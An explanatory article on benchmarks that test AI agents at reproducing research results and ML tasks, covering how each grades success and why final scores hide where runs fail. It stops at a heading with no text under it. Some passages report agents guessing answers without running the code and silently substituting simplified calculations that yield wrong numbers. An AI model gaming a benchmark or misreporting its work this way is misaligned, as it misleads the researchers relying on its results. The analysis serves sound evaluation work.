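# End-to-end benchmarks for research reproduction and machine-learning tasks, and how to find where AI agents fail in them

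## What the benchmarks ask an agent to do

A research-reproduction benchmark tests whether an AI system can produce a result from the materials behind a published paper. The system opens files, installs software, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again, much as a person would. It then submits an answer, often just a number or two, and a grading program compares it with the correct one. Three such benchmarks are ML-Bench, by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023), SUPER, by Bogin, Yang and colleagues (2024), and CORE-Bench, by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024).

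An *agent* is a language model together with the software, called the *scaffold*, that lets it act in a computer environment over many steps. The scaffold contains the prompts, passes the model's commands to the machine, returns the output, manages the memory of earlier steps and determines when to stop. A model without a scaffold only produces text, so a benchmark score always measures the two together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same definitions, with "harness" as another word for scaffold.

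The agent works on a *repository*, the folder of code, data and documentation that authors publish with a paper. It normally includes a README, a text file that explains how to use the rest. Research code rarely runs by itself because it relies on packages that other people wrote. Each required package, in a particular version, is a *dependency*. Some authors supply a *container*, an isolated software environment with the right versions already installed. The usual tool is Docker, which builds the container from a file of instructions called a Dockerfile. Without a container, someone has to do the *environment setup*, which means installing and configuring everything the repository needs before its code can run. Then they have to find the *entry point*, the script that starts the training or analysis.

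The *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, its commands and their outputs. A *final-outcome score* is computed only from what the agent submits or the state in which it leaves the machine, not from the trajectory. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation, not whether the agent claims in its last message to have booked the flight. CORE-Bench, SUPER and ML-Bench all report final-outcome scores, though each has its own rules for what counts as correct.

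### Four kinds of task

In this literature, reproducibility means that running the same analysis again on the same data gives the same result. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes it from replicability, which concerns the same question tested with new data, and from robustness, which concerns other analyses of the same data. Machine-learning authors use the words more loosely, so it is safer to look at what an agent receives and has to produce.

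CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun a paper's own code, which Siegel and colleagues call computational reproducibility. It uses 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, the agent gets the README, the code and the data, but no Dockerfile. It has to get the code running and then answer questions about the output, such as the test accuracy of a neural network after its tenth pass through the training data. Siegel and colleagues took every paper from Code Ocean, a website that stores research code along with a working environment, and kept only those whose results they could reproduce from code that ran in under 45 minutes. Every task therefore has a correct answer, but that answer is based on the code's output, which may not match what the paper reports.

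In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected the faulty tasks and tested newer agents on the resulting set of 39. The best agent solved them all, and several others missed only one.

**Running a repository on new data or settings.** The agent still uses the paper's code, but for an experiment the paper does not report. Some of SUPER's 45 hand-written tasks require a number from the paper, while others change the dataset, the model or the configuration. Bogin and colleagues deliberately chose obscure repositories, with a median of 14 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), because little-used code tends to have worse documentation. To limit computing, a task may have the agent load only the first ten examples of a dataset or train for a single pass. As a result, the correct number often appears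 nowhere in the paper for an agent to copy.

ML-Bench draws on 18 prominent repositories, and its tasks come with user-specified arguments, such as the text prompt and saved model to use when generating an image. The README's examples do not always fit the request, so the agent must work out which options to change. In the version for agents, Tang and colleagues start the agent in a container that lacks the essential packages, so it must install them and also download the data.

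**Reimplementing a method from its paper.** *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, along with clarifications from the original authors, but forbids them to look at the authors' code. The agent has to write its own repository, including a script that runs all the experiments, and the graders then run that script on a fresh machine. The agent doesn't have to deal with outdated packages from someone else's code, but it has to understand the method well enough to build it, and the paper may leave out much of what it needs.

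**Building a model to reach a good score.** *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The agent receives a description and a dataset and has up to 24 hours to submit a file of predictions, which the graders rank against the human leaderboard. As in the other tasks, the agent trains models and debugs code, but it may choose its own method and does not have to reproduce a published number. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) object in *RECLAIM* that a good score of this type does not show whether an agent can run a prescribed method in an unfamiliar environment and recover the reported result. The objection seems right, and it also means that failures on MLE-bench are weak evidence about failures in reproduction.

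RECLAIM cuts across these categories. It contains 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, sorted by what their authors released. In the Run tier, the agent has code, data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the Retrain tier, the weights are missing, so the agent must train the model first. In the Reimplement tier, there is no code. The best agent in each tier reproduced 41% of the papers in Run, 27% in Retrain and 15% in Reimplement. Every agent did worst in Reimplement, but the tiers contain different papers, so the drop between them is not purely an effect of the missing files. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, three of them open-weight, in a deliberately thin scaffold, so these rates are not the limit of what agents could do in 2026.

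### One reproduction from start to finish

A reproduction has four stages: reading the repository, setting up the environment, running the code, and finding and reporting the result. The opening figure of SUPER follows one task through most of these stages. A researcher wants to train a model with a new memory-saving optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), using the code released with the optimizer's paper. The researcher's own training data is in a file on Google Drive. The agent has to report the model's accuracy.

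1. The agent reads the README and enough of the code to learn that `run.py` starts the training and `data_utils.py` loads the data. The figure skips this step, though everything later depends on it.
2. It installs the packages listed in the repository's requirements file. One of them is `transformers`, a widely used library for language models, and the installer fetches version 4.40.2.
3. It downloads the researcher's data file.
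4. It edits `data_utils.py`. The original line loads a standard public dataset; the new one loads the downloaded file.
5. It runs `run.py`, which stops with an error: Python cannot import a function called `default_hp_search_backend`.
6. The agent takes this as a sign of a version conflict, replaces `transformers` with the older version 4.28.1, and runs the script again. Training now finishes in under a minute.
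7. It finds the accuracy in the output, 0.27, and reports it.

The code depended on an older `transformers`, and the repository did not list the version, so the problem began during environment setup but appeared only when the script ran. If the agent had got stuck there, it would have had no accuracy to report, and neither would an agent that never found `run.py`. A developer trying to improve the agent needs to know which of these happened, because better handling of package versions does not help an agent that cannot find the entry point. Readers judging what agents can do also need to know, since a low score could come from a poor understanding of research code or from a few hours spent on installation problems.

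Most tasks in SUPER are about this size. The experts Bogin and colleagues hired needed an average of 44 lines of code in 14 notebook cells (blocks of code that run one at a time). That probably understates the work, because experts could leave failed attempts out of their solutions and read files in an ordinary editor, while an agent has to issue a command each time it looks at a file.

The last stage can be harder than it was here. In CORE-Bench, the answer may be in one of several figures, and many of the repositories written in R produce an entire manuscript as a PDF that the agent has to search.

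### How hard the work is for people

Human researchers often fail to reproduce a paper's results, even with its code and data. Siegel and colleagues list some ordinary reasons: authors do not specify package versions, the new machine has a different processor or operating system, old libraries do not work on new hardware, or results vary from run to run. They also collected counts from earlier studies in many fields. In the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, where volunteers tried to reproduce papers from leading venues, 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were fully reproducible. In six cases, the volunteers could not fully reproduce the paper despite talking with its authors. The corresponding counts were 524 of 1,008 in finance and 77 of 549 in natural language processing. The studies defined success differently, so these counts give little basis for comparing fields.

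Whether a paper can be reproduced depends a good deal on what its authors released. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI papers and allowed up to 40 hours for each attempt. They reproduced, at least in part, 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data (86%), but only 5 of the 15 that shared data alone (33%). *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies those two rates to a decade of AI papers to estimate that 28% were reproducible in 2014 and 64% in 2024. Sharing did increase over that period, but the estimated levels are based on only 22 attempts.

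Better numbers exist for the social and behavioral sciences. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that analysts with both code and data matched every checked statistic in 75% of papers. The rate was 43% with data only and 11% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Even with both code and data, running the code with minimal further effort was enough for only 63% of papers. The pattern resembles the one across RECLAIM's tiers, although the fields and standards of success differ.

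Findings differ on whether good documentation helps. Gundersen and colleagues found no correlation between the quality of a paper's code documentation and success in reproducing it, whereas Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Reproducibility For All*, concluded that complete documentation was among the things that helped most. The two findings may be compatible, because the first study measured whether experienced people eventually got the result, while the second measured how long 93 students took, and how much difficulty they had, with papers that the researchers already knew to be reproducible.

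Of 24 candidate papers, Storks and colleagues could accurately reproduce only three with a single GPU (the type of chip used for training models) and a reasonable amount of time. Setting up the code for each of the three took the researchers about two hours. The students needed from under an hour to nearly 30 hours, and no measure of their skill explained more than about a fifth of that variation. The students rated code setup, data preprocessing and training as the hardest steps.

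People do much better when somebody else has prepared the environment, and computer-science graduate students solved 59 of 68 ML-Bench problems under that condition. Reimplementing a method from its written description is much harder. On three PaperBench papers, doctoral-level machine-learning researchers earned 41% of the available credit after 48 hours in the best of three attempts. The strongest agent that Starace and colleagues compared on the same papers earned 27%.

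Agents have since become useful for this work. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized trial in which five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, using an agent in half of the sessions. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 hit the three-hour limit, while none of the assisted sessions did. Participants reported afterwards that the agent had helped with environment setup in all 25 assisted sessions. The participants were also co-authors of the study, which measured speed but did not check whether each reproduced result was correct.

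## How CORE-Bench, SUPER and ML-Bench decide whether an agent succeeded

CORE-Bench, SUPER and ML-Bench define success differently in their final-outcome scores, so the same run can pass under one benchmark's rule and fail under another's. CORE-Bench requires the agent to answer every question about a paper's results correctly. SUPER gives credit for each value that matches an expert's. ML-Bench requires the agent to get the repository's code to run with the settings the user requested, and its graders do not check the numbers the code produces.

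### CORE-Bench: every answer must be right

Siegel and colleagues started with the 5,090 research packages, called capsules, on Code Ocean and applied ten selection criteria. Besides the limits on field and running time, a capsule had to contain Python or R code and a README, take up less than 10 GB, and run with a fairly simple command. Its output needed labels clear enough for a question to refer to, and its results could not vary much between runs. One rejected capsule printed a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. Each of the 90 remaining capsules appears at three levels of difficulty, which differ in how much help the agent gets, for a total of 270 tasks. Half of the papers are for developing agents and half for testing them.

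Siegel and colleagues wrote the questions from the output of a successful run, asking about things such as a model's accuracy or the label on the axis of a plot. There are 181 questions, between one and eight per paper. The agent gets them in its prompt and writes its answers to `report.json`. It solves the task only if all the answers are correct. Each task has at least one question meant to be impossible to guess, such as one with an open-ended numerical answer.

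Some programs give slightly different numbers each time, so the graders need a tolerance. Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times by hand and accept any number inside the 95% *prediction interval* of those runs. This is a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time, assuming that results scatter around their average in a bell curve. Nadgir and colleagues give the calculation as code in the instructions for their human study:

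mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their results. The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and allows for the small number of runs. With three runs, it is 4.30. Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the margin is 4.30 × 0.02 × 1.155, or about 0.10. The grader would accept any accuracy from about 0.72 to 0.92.

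That range is very wide. Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much a result varies, so the formula uses a margin of about five times the standard deviation. An agent that trained the model with a wrong setting and got 0.75 would pass. This affects few tasks, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs.

The rule is too strict when the answer is a number that never varies. Three identical runs have a standard deviation of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, explains that the grader then rejected correct answers over tiny differences in the last digits, which can arise when the same calculation runs on different machines. In one task, the same accuracy also appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure, and the grader accepted only the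 rounded value.

Nadgir and colleagues loosened the rule in their corrected version of the benchmark to accept answers that fall outside the interval by a negligible amount, and unrounded answers where the reference value is rounded. A separate reimplementation in Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests hosted by the British government, rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the reference value and ignores stray punctuation at the end of questions and answers. A CORE-Bench score therefore depends a little on which grader produced it. This matters most for strong agents, because their few remaining failures may all be borderline.

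### SUPER: values within 0.01 of an expert's

Bogin and colleagues took their repositories from Papers With Code, a database that links papers to their code. They limited the search to research from 2021 or later that dealt with text, read a sample of the repositories, and based each task on an experiment described in the README or in one of the scripts. They then hired freelancers with machine-learning experience to solve the tasks. When a freelancer had to make a choice that the task did not cover, such as a setting with no default value, Bogin and colleagues added that choice to the instructions, so that two agents that did the work properly would get the same result.

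They also reran each solution to check that its values stayed the same to within 0.01, and discarded any that did not work in their test environment, including those that needed a different version of Python. This left 45 of the 50 solutions. Old research code often needs a different Python version, so this filter probably removed some of the harder installation problems.

The agent receives a link to the repository, the task, detailed instructions and an answer template with a slot for each value. It works in a notebook without a GPU and has 30 minutes of execution time. If it runs out of time or reaches its text limit before submitting, it scores zero.

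Otherwise, its score on the task is the share of requested values it got right. A number is right if it is within 0.01 of the expert's. An agent that reports two values and gets one right earns half the credit, where CORE-Bench would give none. The best agent in 2024 averaged 16.3%. Bogin and colleagues describe this as solving 16.3% of the tasks, but partly correct answers add to the average, so the share of tasks with every value right may be lower.

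A fixed tolerance is simpler than a prediction interval, but its strictness depends on the metric's scale. For an accuracy between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of one percentage point. One of the tasks asks for a BLEU score, a measure of translation quality that usually runs from 0 to 100, and on that scale 0.01 allows almost no error. A fixed tolerance would also work badly for noisy results. If the expert's value were 0.82, valid repeat runs of 0.80 and 0.84 would both fail, so it was important to keep only tasks whose results hardly change between runs.

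Hiring experts is expensive, so Bogin and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 604 tasks from the READMEs of other repositories. Nobody has solved these tasks, so there is no correct answer to compare with. The grader checks only that the script named in the task ran for at least ten seconds without printing an exception, the error message Python gives when a program crashes. The minimum time is meant to catch scripts that stop at once, for instance because an argument is missing.

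This is a rough substitute. To test it, Bogin and colleagues applied it to 152 smaller problems with known answers, which they had cut out of the expert solutions. The verdict agreed with the accuracy score in 69% of cases. The two disagreed when, for example, a script ran long enough to pass but crashed before producing a result, or produced the right answer and then crashed while drawing a figure. They also inspected 100 of the automatic tasks and judged 81 feasible. Most of the rest had dead links, missing code or requests that made no sense. Bogin and colleagues intend the automatic set for developing agents, and it seems too unreliable for much else.

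### ML-Bench: code that runs as requested

Eight computer-science graduate students built ML-Bench from the READMEs of its 18 repositories. According to Tang and colleagues, the students picked practical tasks, about nine per repository, and listed the parameters people commonly set when running them. Combining different values of these parameters produced 9,641 examples. ChatGPT wrote an instruction for each combination, and the students used templates to produce the reference code, then checked that it ran with the right arguments.

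The large number of examples is a little misleading, because nine tasks for each of 18 repositories makes only about 160 distinct tasks. Most of the examples are for training models, and the test set has 260. To save money, Tang and colleagues tested agents on just 68 of those.

ML-Bench requires the code to execute and to use the parameters in the instruction. For example, if a user wants an image of a girl riding a horse, made with a particular saved model, the code must call the right script with that description and that model. These requirements apply in both of the benchmark's settings, one for models that write code for a prepared environment and one for agents. An agent must also save its solution in a file, such as `run.sh`, that carries out the request.

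Bogin and colleagues object that ML-Bench does not check whether the resulting metrics are correct. This is a weakness, because a training script can load the wrong column of a dataset, run to the end and print a meaningless accuracy, and ML-Bench will count it as a success. Still, many of the tasks have no single correct output to compare with, as with the girl on the horse. Checking the parameters also catches runs that use the wrong settings but happen to give the right result, which comparing numbers can miss.

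Tang and colleagues report that the best agent on ML-Bench in 2024 had a success rate of 76.47%, though they also list 51 solved problems, which would be 75% of 68. That agent used GPT-4o, as did the best agents on CORE-Bench and SUPER, whose success rates were 21% and 16.3%. ML-Bench's more lenient rule does not seem to explain the gap by itself, because SUPER's automatic tasks have an even more lenient rule, and the best agent on them, also using GPT-4o, reached only 18.8%. Even if a fifth of those tasks are impossible, that is far below 76%. The obscurity of SUPER's repositories probably accounts for part of the gap, and differences between the scaffolds may too. On ML-Bench, GPT-4 solved 59% of the problems in one scaffold and 9% in another.

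### Counting more than one attempt

Agents do not behave the same way every time, so many benchmarks also report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Running the agent exactly k times would give a noisy estimate. Researchers instead run it n times, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. If an agent succeeds once in five runs, pass@1 is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2, and pass@3 is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Headline scores for agents are normally pass@1.

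On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues found that their best agent's score rose from 22% with one attempt to 31% with three. All three attempts succeeded on only 9% of tasks. Of the 45 tasks, the agent solved 14 at least once but only four every time. A failed run on one of the other ten is weak evidence that the task was beyond the agent.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. In a Kaggle competition, an agent can set aside some of the training data and compare its attempts on that. A researcher trying to reproduce a result with unfamiliar code may have no such test.

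### MLE-bench and MLAgentBench: scoring the quality of a model

MLE-bench scores an agent's predictions with the competition's own metric and then ranks them against the human teams, since there is no correct answer to match. Chan and colleagues screened 586 competitions by hand and selected 75, leaving out those whose grading they could not replicate. Kaggle often keeps the test data secret, so for many competitions they made a new test set from part of the training data.

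The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams took part, in the top 100 if there were 250 to 999, and in the top 10% if there were more. The best agent in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold built for Kaggle, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. When it had eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. The comparison with people is only approximate, partly because agents can use techniques that did not exist when some of the competitions took place.

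MLE-bench also checks how the agent got its result. The agent must make its predictions with a model it built, and it may not look up solutions online. Chan and colleagues provide a tool that searches the agent's logs for violations, and they disqualify code that is more than 60% similar to any of the 50 leading public solutions for the competition.

The medal rate had more than doubled by October 2025, when *The FM Agent* (2025) reported medals in 43.56% of the full set. Results from 2026 are hard to compare with that figure. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a rate of 85.71%, based on six medals in seven competitions, which were chosen from the 22 easiest and attempted once each. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 competitions, also with a single attempt, but excludes the public leaderboard from its comparison because the entries there were produced under different conditions and average several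 runs. The 43.56% is best read as a late-2025 result, and agents in 2026 can probably do better.

Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) ran experiments on 17 of the competitions. One competition accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals, and nine yielded no medals. One method won more golds than another that had a better average placing. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on average placing, which also reflects progress too small to earn a medal.

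MLAgentBench is an earlier, smaller benchmark of the same type. Bogin and colleagues count 15 problems in it, while Tang and colleagues count 13. It measures success by accuracy on test data. The agent improves a machine-learning experiment contained in a single script, so it does not have to understand or install an unfamiliar repository.

### Two hard cases

The differences between the rules are clearest in runs that are partly right. For example, one agent might use the wrong settings but happen to get the right number, while another might do everything else correctly but copy its answer from the wrong column of the results.

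| Benchmark | Wrong settings, right number | Correct run, wrong column |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Pass | Fail |
| SUPER, expert tasks | Pass | No credit for that value |
| SUPER, automatic tasks | Pass if the script ran | Pass if the script ran |
| ML-Bench | Fail | Pass |

The first case is more likely than it sounds, especially on SUPER's deliberately small tasks. In one of them, the agent must train a language model with a particular learning rate (the size of each adjustment to its weights) and report the accuracy, using only ten training examples and ten test examples. The model processes up to 16 examples before each adjustment, so its weights are adjusted only once. With ten test examples, the accuracy can only be a multiple of 0.1. An agent that used the wrong learning rate could easily get the same answer as the expert.

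An agent may not need to run the paper's code to answer a CORE-Bench question. Nadgir and colleagues found a question that asked for the label of a blue line in a plot. An agent could guess the answer because a common plotting library assigns its colors in a fixed order. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered "<0.05" when asked for a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, because papers so often report that.

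Which shortcuts to allow is partly a matter of judgment. Nadgir and colleagues removed or edited tasks that an agent could pass by guessing or by reading an existing file. They did not object when an agent ran only the code it needed, or wrote its own short script that correctly computed the answer. That seems reasonable for checking one result, but such a pass does not show that the agent could have reproduced the whole paper.

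Two agents received a zero on the same CORE-Bench task for different reasons. The task was to report how well a method for grouping drugs performs when it combines several types of data. An agent running GPT-5.4 computed all four scores in the comparison but reported the one for drug-sensitivity data alone. Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, could not load a required package and used a simplified calculation that skipped the preprocessing.

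## Why a final score does not say where a run failed

Two agents can get the same score but need different fixes, because an agent has to get through several stages to succeed and the grader checks only the final output. In an example from Bogin and colleagues, an agent that loads the data but never trains the model scores the same as one that fails at the start.

### Three agents with the same score

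Suppose that a reproduction consists of setup, running the code and reporting the result, and that an agent must succeed at all of them. Its success rate on whole tasks is then

setup rate × running rate × reporting rate

The running rate counts only runs with a working environment, and the reporting rate counts only runs in which the code worked. The table compares three hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Setup | Running | Reporting | Score | Score with perfect setup | Score with perfect running |
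|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at setup | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Weak at running | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Equal at all stages | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

All three agents solve 21.6% of tasks, close to the best agent's 2024 score on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. A tool that installed every environment perfectly would more than triple the score of the agent that is weak at setup, but would hardly help the agent that is weak at running code. A developer who knew only the scores would have no reason to expect this difference.

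The score does set a lower limit on the success rate at each stage. No rate can exceed 1, so an agent that scores 0.216 must succeed at least 21.6% of the time at every stage, and one that scores 0.97 must succeed at least 97% of the time. The ambiguity is therefore worst for weak agents, whose rates could fall anywhere in a wide range. A strong agent has only a few failures, and a developer can look at them one by one.

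### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The scores for perfect setup assume that code would run as often in the environments the agent currently fails to build as in those it builds. That is doubtful for real repositories, because one with unlisted dependencies may well have other problems too. Suppose the agent that is weak at setup would get the code running in only half of the repositories it cannot set up now. Perfect setup would then raise its score to (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) × 0.8, or about 0.50, instead of 0.72.

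Success at one stage also depends on the state the previous stage left behind. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started five coding agents from work that another agent had submitted as complete but that still failed some hidden tests. The agents received the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. On tasks in code repositories, the typical starting state already passed 98.4% of the tests, yet the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the beginning. These were software tasks, and the flawed work came from a different agent, but an almost correct environment could plausibly cause similar trouble in a research reproduction.

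An agent's own mistakes can have a similar effect because they stay in the text the model reads. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model stayed accurate for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and attributes this to the model seeing fewer of its past errors. Removing the older turns worked because the test did not require the model to remember anything from much earlier, as a reproduction usually does.

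Agents also go back and fix earlier mistakes. In the SUPER example, the agent fixed its environment only after the training script had crashed, so it is hard to say when it "passed" setup. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks and found that in 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

An agent can sometimes skip a stage by using a *fallback*, another route to the answer after the intended one fails. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents that gave up on a paper's code and wrote their own succeeded in 67.8% of 59 cases. Suppose the agent that is weak at setup used a fallback whenever setup failed, and the fallback gave the right answer half the time. Its score would be 0.216 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.57. Perfect setup would then add only 0.15, compared with 0.50 without the fallback.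 The final score would also no longer set a lower limit on each stage's success rate, since this agent scores 0.57 with a setup rate of 0.3.

When an agent gets stuck early, its run gives no evidence of how it would have done on later steps. An agent with a setup rate of 0.3 would reach a paper's code in only 13 or 14 of CORE-Bench's 45 tasks, and any estimate of how well it runs code would depend on those few. Early failures can also hide flaws in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues note that many of the faulty questions and shortcuts in CORE-Bench were hard to find earlier because weaker agents did not get far enough to encounter them.

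Repairs and fallbacks make it even harder to tell from a final score where a run failed, because they create more ways to reach the same score. Developers also can't predict the effect of an improvement by multiplying the stages' success rates, even if they know all of them.

### The same score with different failures

The clearest real example comes from the corrected version of CORE-Bench, on which Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode. It scored 82.1% in both, solving 32 of the 39 tasks and failing seven. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so the model failed only one task in both scaffolds. It solved that task in a third scaffold, Claude Code.

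The comparison shows that two agents can have the same score and almost entirely different failures, but not that each scaffold made a different set of tasks solvable. Two independent runs, each with an 82% chance of success on every task, would be expected to differ on 39 × 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 tasks, or about 11.5, so running the same agent twice might have produced much of this disagreement. The scaffolds were not the only difference either, because Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent.

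CORE-Agent and OpenCode also failed in different ways. Across all the models Nadgir and colleagues tested, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures involved a wrong metric or calculation, while none of OpenCode's 20 did.

Agents with equal scores can also differ in how far they get on tasks they don't finish. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 prompts. Each fully completed 26% of them. NanoBot partly completed four more, bringing its total to 43%, while OpenClaw partly completed none. A difference of four prompts is weak evidence about which agent is better in general, but the full-completion rate alone would not show the difference at all.

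### What "where it failed" can mean

Even with the full trajectory, people can disagree about where a run failed because they mean different things by "where". They may mean the *stopping point*, the stage the run had reached when it ended, which is the easiest to establish. They may also mean the *first error*, the earliest step at which something went wrong, whether or not it mattered.

An agent's mistake can come many steps before the first visible sign of it. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2 it tried to enter the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and got an error because it was not in a repository. Someone who looked only at the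 end of the log might conclude that the agent had trouble with the command for saving files.

The first error is often harmless, as the many successful recoveries show. What a developer usually wants is the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition for systems in which several agents take turns. For a single agent it reduces to the following. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one. Step t is decisive if

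Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

The definition is somewhat imprecise, because which error counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues specify that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that a perfect agent takes over. Correcting even a harmless early slip would then lead to success, so the decisive error would be little more than the first error. If the original agent continues instead, it may make another, unrelated mistake. Correcting either mistake alone might then not save the run, in which case no error would be decisive.

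Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, most of them from Zhang and colleagues' collection. The model found a second, independent fault in 34 of them. For 88 runs, they also compared the point where the error began with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. The two coincided in 40 runs. The error began earlier in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. Most of the runs came from multi-agent systems answering questions, so the proportions may not hold for research reproduction.

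Chance is another difficulty, because an agent that succeeds after a step is corrected might have succeeded on a second try anyway. *MASIF* (2026) tested this by restoring failed runs partway through and letting them continue, with or without a correction. In one system for solving math problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded without a correction, and correcting the suspected step brought no clear further benefit. In four other setups, corrections helped substantially more than a plain retry. Without such a comparison, no one can say that fixing a particular step would have saved a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object more broadly that most researchers identify causes of failure just by reading finished transcripts, which cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

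Developers often want to identify a *missing ability*, something the agent cannot do reliably, such as resolving version conflicts. A decisive error occurs in a single run, and one failure is weak evidence of a missing ability, as the repeated attempts on CORE-Bench showed. The type of error also matters. Zhao and colleagues distinguish errors caused by a lack of knowledge from those in which the agent had the necessary information but ignored or misread it.

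Finally, the *responsible component* may be the model, the scaffold or the benchmark. Knowing the step where a run went wrong does not identify it. In *CodeTracer* (2026), setup steps sometimes fail for outside reasons, such as a network timeout or a missing package. Annotators count such a step as the agent's error only if the agent could have avoided the problem. Wang and colleagues found 25 runs in Zhang and colleagues' collection in which a content filter had crashed the agent in charge and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those runs, human annotators had blamed one of the other agents, which may well have made mistakes but had not given the answer that the grader marked wrong.

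### A failed run with several explanations

The failed Opus 4.5 run on the drug-grouping task shows how much the choice of meaning matters. The agent, working in CORE-Agent, could not load rJava, a package that lets R programs use Java. According to Nadgir and colleagues, it installed Java and changed the configuration, but neither fixed the problem. It then fell back on the simplified calculation, without the preprocessing, and got the value wrong.

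The run ended at the reporting stage, because the agent finished and submitted an answer. Counting runs by how far they got would group it with runs that had no trouble with installation. The first error is harder to locate, because the failure to load rJava is a symptom, and the mistake behind it could be an installation choice many steps earlier. If the machine lacked something the agent could not have supplied, the agent may have made no mistake before it chose the fallback.

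Two errors could plausibly be the decisive one. If rJava had loaded, the agent would probably have run the paper's code and got the right value. It might also have got the right value without rJava if it had kept the preprocessing in its own version of the calculation. Under the rule of choosing the earliest error, the setup failure is decisive, provided the agent could have fixed rJava. Both explanations are guesses without reruns that make each correction.

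Developers may find it more useful to fix the agent's choice of fallback than the failed installation. Some packages will always fail to install, and an agent that reports this is more helpful than one that returns a wrong number without mentioning the failure, even though both score zero on CORE-Bench.

In another run of the same task, using OpenCode, Opus 4.5 resolved a series of version conflicts, ran the full analysis and passed, so it can sometimes handle a difficult installation. In a third run, using Claude Code, it could not compile a different package, wrote its own version of the analysis with different preprocessing, and failed. In two of the three runs, the model changed the calculation when it could not install a package. This suggests poor judgment about fallbacks at least as much as weak installation skills, though three runs are a small sample.

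The benchmark probably didn't cause the failure, since other agents solved the task. It is less clear whether the model or the scaffold caused it. The same model succeeded in OpenCode, but with extended reasoning turned on, and it ran only once in each scaffold. The different scaffold, the extended reasoning, or chance could explain why it succeeded there.

### The case for scoring only the outcome

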